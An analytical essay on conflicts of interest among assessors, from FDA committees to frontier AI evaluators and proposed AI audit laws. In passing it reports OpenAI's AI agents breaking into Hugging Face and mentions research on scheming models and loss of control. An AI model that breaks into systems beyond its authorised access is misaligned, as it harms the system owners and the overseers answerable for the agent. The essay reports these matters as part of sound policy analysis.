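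Cooper and Golec also found that the answer depends on how a conflict is defined. Under the FDA's narrow definition, conflicted members were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were less likely to. In a small study of a Japanese gout guideline, *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict*, all 8 conflicted members voted against using a drug on one question, while 2 of the 18 others voted for it. Eight people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result suggests that a conflict doesn't always push people in the expected direction.

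Recent work has found ties that the FDA's screening largely overlooks. Patient and consumer representatives sit on many committees, and drug companies fund some of the groups they belong to. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that 38% of the meetings studied had at least one representative with such a tie. The study measured how common the ties were, not whether they affected votes. In the Searle Civil Justice Institute's data, patient representatives with declared conflicts voted for approval 86% of the time, compared with 68% for those without, but the numbers were small and the gap could be due to chance.

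Nobody has assigned conflicts of interest to FDA advisers at random. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review that searched the literature up to November 2024, found 18 studies with relevant figures. Its reviewers assessed them with a checklist for cross-sectional research, which compares people without assigning them to groups. More studies of this kind could make the estimates more precise, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of a conflict from other differences between advisers who have one and those who don't.

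### From existing ties to possible ones

The evidence that conflicts of interest bias assessments is strongest when the assessed party chooses and pays the assessor, because the Gujarat experiment changed that arrangement directly and records from supplier factories are consistent with its results. There is also good evidence of bias when assessors work for one side and when they leave to join a particular company. The evidence on consulting fees is mixed.

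Friendship is harder to study because nobody records it. As a rough substitute, Guan and colleagues (2016) looked at whether Chinese auditors had attended the same university as their clients' executives. Auditors who had gave more favourable opinions, and their clients more often corrected profits downwards later. This is reasonable evidence that social ties matter, although people from the same university are not necessarily friends.

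The rules treat shareholdings more strictly than any other tie, but there is little evidence about them. Auditors are not allowed to hold shares in their clients, so there are few cases to compare. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had little or no measurable effect on the share prices of the companies involved, so an adviser with a modest holding would gain little by voting for a drug. The best reason to ban small shareholdings is still that the rule is easy to follow and check.

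Most of these studies measure ties that already existed, so they are only indirect evidence about ties that might develop. The study of departing credit analysts, for example, covers people who got the job. It doesn't single out analysts who hoped for one but never received an offer, and they may have been just as lenient or not lenient at all. But the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment had only just been told which side they were on, so a tie doesn't need years to take effect.

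The closest study of weak ties concerns what the FDA calls appearance issues, such as when a company funds research at a committee member's university but the member has no part in it. Lurie and colleagues examined meetings between 2008 and 2014 and found no association between these ties and the votes. Of 151 votes cast by members with only such ties, 87% agreed with the majority. Excluding those members would not have reversed any committee's decision, though it would have produced one tied vote. Lurie called the result reassuring but acknowledged that the study was too small to detect modest effects.

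In the earlier break-even example, the conflicted assessor could find 80% of dangerous flaws and the replacement 70%, so the regulator should switch if the conflict hides more than an eighth of what the first assessor finds. The auditors chosen by Gujarat's factories hid about two-thirds of violations, far above that threshold. If an exclusive tie to a sponsor raises support for a drug from 60% to 69%, it removes about 23% of the votes against the drug. That is also above the threshold, provided that the tie causes the difference and that those votes would have been correct.

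If the tie is only potential, with a one in three chance of becoming real during the assessment and no effect unless it does, the average loss falls to about 8%, and the regulator should keep the more skilled assessor. That conclusion depends on both assumptions, and no study has measured either. A regulator could avoid relying on them by asking the assessor to rule out the job or the contract before starting. The assessor gives up little by agreeing if the tie is only a possibility.

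## The ties of today's frontier AI evaluators and how they are handled

Few organisations outside the AI companies can assess a frontier model in depth. A regulator that disqualified every evaluator with a tie to the industry might struggle to find replacements, because many of the alternatives have ties too.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Transluce studies how models behave and how well companies test them. Goodfire analyses the computations inside models, and Epoch AI builds benchmarks, standard sets of problems for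 comparing models. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such groups, has twelve members, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

Governments also have evaluators. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using. Government evaluators do not depend on developers' fees, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

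Some of the private groups now have a lot of money. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million that October. Skilled people may be scarcer than money. METR's website names at least 25 technical staff. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, only three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

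### Fees, donors, shares and past jobs

A tie does not show that a report is biased. METR depends on Anthropic for model access, yet METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. The review shows that METR is willing to criticise a company it depends on, though one harsh review does not prove that access never influences METR.

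The most familiar tie is payment. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate, and it has run evaluations for all the major AI developers. Although its fee does not depend on its findings, its chance of another contract might. According to its *About Apollo*, the company is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. If a developer it evaluates bought Watcher, Apollo would be assessing one of its customers.

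METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could still withdraw this benefit, although it is smaller than a fee.

Donors can connect an evaluator to AI companies indirectly. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Epoch's $22.7 million came from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors include Dustin Moskovitz, another early Anthropic investor. Bak-Coleman expects defenders of these groups to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. That stops the donors from profiting personally, but the charity may still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. However, donors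 who fund research on AI risks may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones, so it is hard to predict which way this tie would bias an evaluator.

Owning shares is a more direct tie. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so someone who leaves a company to join an evaluator may still own shares in it. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

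Evaluators who sell their shares in a former employer still have a tie to it from having worked there. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which opened in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Someone with that background knows where a company's weaknesses are likely to be. They may also feel loyalty to former colleagues or hold a grudge against them.

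The hardest tie to remove is evaluators' need for future access, since only the developer can provide an unreleased model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post about the test, as METR (2026) noted at the top. METR says that in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader choosing between two companies' products might have wanted those comparisons.

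If DeAngelo's model of auditors were applied to METR, access would replace the fee, and donations would be the other income METR could lose if it were caught hiding a problem.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only in January 2025, after an online post drew attention to it.

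Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and Besiroglu said it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems it had.

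Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. This is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

The funding gave Epoch a reason to please OpenAI. Separately, OpenAI's access to the answers would have weakened the test even if Epoch had been completely impartial. The access problem has a technical fix. MINT Research describes a 2026 pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

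As with the arbitrator in *Commonwealth Coatings*, nobody showed that the money had affected the work, but people who might have objected did not know about it in time. This was more than an oversight, because the contract barred disclosure, and an evaluator bound by such a contract cannot keep a promise to disclose its conflicts.

### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR published its findings on 5 November, while Anthropic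 was preparing to sell shares to the public.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and links to the disclosures in METR's own report. That report also included a checklist from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR answered no to the question of whether any of the staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. The answer was correct because the evaluator was only discussing a job.

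This is very close to the case of the offshore inspector, and the OECD would call it an actual conflict. The study of credit analysts who inflated their future employers' ratings is a reason to take it seriously. But it is not obvious which answer Anthropic would have wanted, because evidence of rapid progress could impress investors just before a share sale but also alarm regulators. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had "complete independence" in reaching them. His agreement does not show whether the job talks had any effect.

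The conflict matters more because outsiders cannot check the result. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Infobae reports that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

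The evaluator's influence depended on what they did and how closely colleagues reviewed it. Disclosing the talks was much better than concealing them, but readers still have to guess how much to discount the findings. METR could have avoided this by taking the evaluator off the assessment when the talks began, or by asking them to postpone the talks until the assessment was over. Either would probably have been much easier than replacing METR.

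### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic as an investor and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on why it invested. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, a Goodfire shareholder would benefit from a Goodfire report that made OpenAI look bad.

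Anthropic invested only $1 million, 2% of the money raised in that round, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

OpenAI's own dealings with Goodfire look more important. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. IT之家's summary of that article says a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. That was over four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion, which SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) also reports. No deal followed. Goodfire's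 managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

Turning down the offer is some evidence of independence, but the reason for doing so makes OpenAI a potential customer, and a future buyer could return. Goodfire's owners would gain far more from OpenAI's goodwill than Anthropic could lose on a $1 million investment. The two ties would bias Goodfire in opposite directions, but we should not expect such unequal ties to cancel out. A rule that covered only investments by rivals would catch Anthropic's investment but miss the more worrying tie to OpenAI.

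How much these ties matter depends on Goodfire's role at OpenAI. Goodfire will monitor training runs and help debug models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. This is close to ordinary consulting, where a friendly relationship with the client does little harm. The relationship would become a problem if the public treated Goodfire's findings as independent assurance, because Goodfire would then be vouching for models it had helped fix, like an accounting firm auditing a system it designed.

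### What the written policies require

METR and Apollo disagree about whether an evaluator should take money from AI companies. METR considers independent funding part of keeping its research accurate. It refuses payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

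Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should pay evaluators fairly, as they do in more established industries, at least until a better system exists. Apollo will not accept pay that depends on its findings. It also will not take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

The Gujarat experiment gives some support to both, since auditors there became more honest when they were better paid and the factories no longer chose or paid them. METR has removed the fee and Apollo has limited the fee's influence, but developers still decide whether to give either evaluator access.

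For other ties, METR has its staff write down the details of any potential conflict and imagine publishing them. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment, according to the passage Bak-Coleman quotes. This is a reasonable-observer test like the one for judges, except that METR applies it to itself. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain, so it can continue an assessment despite an unresolved conflict.

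AEF-1 treats control more strictly than other ties. The company that provides the system must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The section on conflicts requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and asks specifically about ties such as shares and current jobs.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and several heads of evaluation groups, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter would rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that have other significant commercial business with one. It would allow companies to pay for evaluations as long as the pay does not depend on the findings.

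| Policy | Money from AI companies | What happens when there is a potential conflict |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment, but accepts free access and tokens | Mitigation where possible, then disclosure |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that do not depend on findings; no separate grants or investments | Recusal of anyone with a financial interest; refusal of work if pay depends on the outcome |
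| AEF-1 | The assessed company must not have financial control | Disclosure; control by the assessed company breaches the standard |
| Open letter | No pay that depends on findings, and no other significant business | Disclosure and mitigation; exclusion if a frontier company owns or governs the evaluator |

Of these rules, only Apollo's recusal rule automatically removes an individual because of a tie. It covers financial interests, but it is unclear whether a conversation about a job counts as one. A rule that explicitly covered such conversations would settle the question before anyone had an incentive to interpret it in their own favor.

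### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman published two critiques of the evaluators, on 28 November and 3 December 2026. In the first, he describes the links between AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and how staff move freely among them. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were an organisation called "Cleaner Futures". He argues that the public may reasonably doubt the evaluators' independence even if they are all honest.

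The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but a map of connections can't show how strong each one is, so a former adviser looks much like a major investor. Bak-Coleman is not neutral either, since he dismisses the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity, which is close to what many of these groups worry about.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he later argued in a critique that the standard is full of loopholes. He complained that its roughly 19 pages don't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work.

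Bak-Coleman's best-supported objection is that AEF-1's employment question covers only current jobs, omitting recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. He says the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention that history. He also cites Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI, contributed to its published safety documentation for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

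AEF-1's wording supports him on the checklist question but not on the standard as a whole. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts covers a job offer or a recent employer, even if the checklist doesn't. METR appears to have disclosed its evaluator's job talks even though the checklist answer was no. Still, people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so adding one about the past few years and any current job talks would be an easy improvement.

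He is also right that the clause on control mentions only the company under assessment. OpenAI could control an evaluator that was assessing Anthropic without breaching the clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. American heart associations treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and let a panel member with such a tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. AEF-1's employment question already mentions direct competitors, so adding them to the clause on control would be easy.

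Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then assesses that company. He says none of the checklist's specific questions would catch this. But the SEC's rules for company auditors are not much stricter, because they disregard a sibling's shares unless the holding is over 5% of the company. His example is troubling because the evaluator gave the shares away to avoid the rule, and the general disclosure duty seems to cover such a transfer.

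Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot prevent a company from using future access to influence an evaluation, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A disclosure rule could fix the donor problem, at least for large donors. It would do little about access, since everyone already knows that evaluators want to be invited back. The open letter proposes protections against retaliation and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. These would help an evaluator survive losing access but would not restore it. A legal duty on developers to admit auditors, such as the one Illinois will impose from 2028, could do more about access.

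Bak-Coleman calls these evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. He shows that ties exist and that a checklist misses some of them, but he does not identify any finding that a tie changed. The open letter concedes that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective, so both sides agree that the rules are unfinished.

### OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

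In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced that METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire had agreed to work as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to some of its systems and staff. OpenAI said they would see some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models. Many AI safety researchers objected that this was much less than Altman had promised.

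Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The same report quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams.

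The other assessments are narrow too. METR will initially study misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR proposed. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

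These limits restrict what an evaluator can find out and publish, but they are not conflicts of interest, because they don't give the evaluator a reason to prefer one answer to another. An evaluator with no ties could write an accurate, reassuring report about one training run while a serious problem went unnoticed in another.

Some of the terms could still make a conflict worse. If OpenAI can reject members of an evaluator's team, it can keep out the people it expects to be toughest. Short pilots also leave evaluators hoping for an extension. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and METR has yet to agree the scope of a second assessment. Both evaluators will write up their first findings while OpenAI decides how much access to give them next.

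OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and security, and giving many outsiders an employee's access would create risks. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said it fired them over how they had shared information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

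Apollo negotiated some protection against these limits. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can verify. It cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

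## What AI laws and bills require of auditors and certifiers

No federal law in the United States protects outside evaluators or sets rules on their conflicts of interest, so Apollo had to bargain with OpenAI for its protections. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union regulates the bodies that certify some AI systems. The most detailed American rules on evaluators' independence are in a bill that Congress has not passed.

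### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law sets no conditions on the evaluators' independence. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow much the same approach.

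Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to admit outside auditors from 2028, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a different one the next year. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah legislators are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay the auditor.

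### Annual audits under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House in July 2026. It would apply one set of rules to annual compliance audits and another to the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that the government would license to assess the largest developers.

The audits would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, have earned over $50 million in the past three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. Each year, the company would have to hire a third party to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. It could not hire an auditor if either had a "financial interest in the other", and it could not make any payment depend on the results.

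However, the audit report must list "any conflicts of interest of personnel involved in the audit". The drafters evidently expected some people with conflicts to work on audits. Financial ties between the two organisations would therefore disqualify the auditor, while its employees' other ties would only have to be disclosed.

The FRONTIER Act defines neither "financial interest" nor "conflict of interest", so it is unclear how it would treat some common ties. Under the SEC's rule for company auditors, the whole firm would be disqualified if a member of the audit team owned shares in the developer. Under the bill, the shares belong to the employee and not obviously to the "third party", so listing them might be enough. Listing might also be enough for an employee who is discussing a job with the developer, as METR's evaluator was with Anthropic. If the employee only hopes for a job there,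 an auditor could argue that there is no conflict to list.

The public would also learn of a conflict only after the audit was over, because the list goes into the finished report, which the developer publishes within 30 days of receiving it. Company auditors, by contrast, must tell a company's audit committee about their ties before taking it on as a client. A developer that hired a barred auditor could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation, but the bill does not provide for cancelling or repeating the audit.

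### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. A conflict of interest could do more damage here than in a compliance audit, because the IVO would have more discretion.

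The rules on independence are accordingly broader. To get a licence, an applicant must have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", not just from the company under assessment. A rival's investment, such as Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, could therefore count against an IVO that assessed OpenAI. If a material change later compromises an IVO's independence, the government must revoke its licence.

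An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and its lead partner would have to certify in each report that the IVO is "free from conflicts of interest, as defined by regulations issued under this Act". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write those regulations. The regulations would have to cover the IVO's funding sources and revenue and require it to audit its own staff and leaders for independence. The bill does not specify whether a potential conflict counts.

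That definition could determine when an IVO can sign a certificate. For example, an IVO's chief assessor might hope to work for the developer one day but not have approached it. If the Under Secretary adopted the definition in the federal purchasing rules, which covers possible bias, the IVO might have to take the assessor off the work before signing. If the regulations covered only existing financial ties, it could sign without doing so.

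"Free from" is strict, and the bill provides no waivers, so an unresolved potential conflict would disqualify the IVO if "conflict of interest" is defined broadly. If the definition is narrow, the public might never learn of the potential conflict, because the bill requires annual audits, but not IVO reports, to list the conflicts of individual staff. The Under Secretary could extend that requirement to IVO reports by regulation.

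The section on IVOs also omits the ban on financial interests and pay tied to results, which applies only to the annual auditor. This may be an oversight that the regulations would correct. A harder problem is that the developer hires the IVO and would presumably pay it. An organisation that gets all its income from AI developers is hardly independent of the AI industry in the ordinary sense. The Under Secretary would have to disregard the fee, as the SEC does for company auditors, or find someone else to pay the IVO.

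An IVO would also recommend corrections and then give an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. Because the developer would make the corrections, this is a milder form of self-review than when an auditor reviews an accounting system it designed. But an assessor may still be reluctant to admit that a remedy it proposed has failed.

### What happens to a lenient verifier

Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the repeat readings in the Gujarat experiment, except that the bill would not require the new assessments to be regular or random.

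An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer had failed to make. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government remove those whose work "does not hold up in the field". But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might go for years without an obvious failure. Meanwhile, developers could choose the IVO they expected to be easiest on them.

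Lawsuits would do little to discourage leniency by IVOs, which would have much less reason than company auditors to fear the courts. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless someone seriously injured, or the representative of someone killed or seriously injured, could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Nobody could sue it for property damage, however large. The immunity is there because few organisations would risk a billion-dollar claim in return for an assessment fee.

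An IVO may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in a report, and it could lose its licence for falsely stating that it had no conflicts. But the daily fines for breaking the section's rules apply to developers, not IVOs. Because IVOs' liability is so weak, the bill relies heavily on the definition of a conflict, which it leaves to the Under Secretary. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry and what threatened their independence.

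### The bill's prospects

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join a package ready for a floor vote in December. Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any bill that has not passed will have to be reintroduced.

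The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning third-party audits and verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of this kind of statute. One change in the revision Trahan outlined on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could then set stricter rules for auditors even if the federal regulations defined conflicts of interest narrowly.

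### Anthropic's draft and the voluntary alternatives

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department instead of needing a licence, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. Licensing lets the government refuse or remove evaluators that are not independent, while registration only identifies them.

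In comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information and made clear that companies would employ auditors on a continuing basis. He also said it gave officials almost no power to make rules, though he thought there might be good reason to limit that power if one did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. With so little rulemaking power, any conflict of interest the drafters failed to foresee would remain outside the law until Congress amended it.

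Under this plan, the Commerce Department would ask a court to block a dangerous model, "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. The evaluator's independence would matter a great deal, because a lenient evaluator could deprive the government of the evidence it needed. In his statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino also promised to make clearer that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

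The White House has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing and directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so it cannot legally disqualify an evaluator.

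Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, introduced in November, would require developers to submit their most capable models to the National Security Agency for assessment before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Like the offshore inspector, government reviewers could still hope for a job at the developer. The bill would generally let a company release its model if the agency missed its review deadline.

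### Europe's rules for certifiers

The EU's AI Act has stricter independence rules, though they do not apply to the certification of frontier models. Some systems it classes as high-risk, including certain biometric systems, need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation approved by a national authority to assess them. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems.

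They also may not engage in any activity that "might conflict" with their independence of judgement, and the article specifically mentions consultancy. The word "might" makes this one of the clearest rules against potential conflicts in AI law. A certifier that sold advice to AI providers could not defend itself by showing that the advice never influenced a certificate. It is less clear whether privately hoping for a future job counts as an "activity", although negotiating for one probably does.

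Article 31 follows a template that the EU adopted in 2008 for product safety laws. The template also forbids certifiers to pay their managers and assessors according to the results or number of assessments. The international standards for organisations that certify products (ISO/IEC 17065) and companies' management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1) take a similar approach. Both treat a certifier as objective if it has no conflicts of interest, or has resolved them so that they do not adversely influence its work. An unresolved conflict is therefore a breach, but mitigating a conflict can be enough to comply.

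Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier's dependence on client fees counts as a potential threat to impartiality. Certifiers must manage such threats continually, and people who have advised a client generally may not audit it for two years afterward. An accreditation body then checks the certifier, which reduces the problem of assessors judging their own conflicts. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, suggested at the event Keith covered that AI audits could draw on ISO standards, but he wanted legislators to decide first what an audit would measure. Impartiality rules cannot replace that decision, because even an impartial certifier needs to know what to certify.

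Notified bodies have had to meet these rules since August 2025, but amendments in 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for most of the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, most providers of the listed systems will be allowed to assess their own systems, and those that need a notified body can usually choose which one to hire.

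### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Frontier models fall under a separate part of the AI Act, which does not require a certificate from a notified body. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have independent external evaluators test its most capable models, in addition to its own tests. It may skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early enough but found no qualified evaluators. The second exception is somewhat like the rule of necessity for judges, but it lets the developer rely on its own staff, who have the most obvious conflict of interest.

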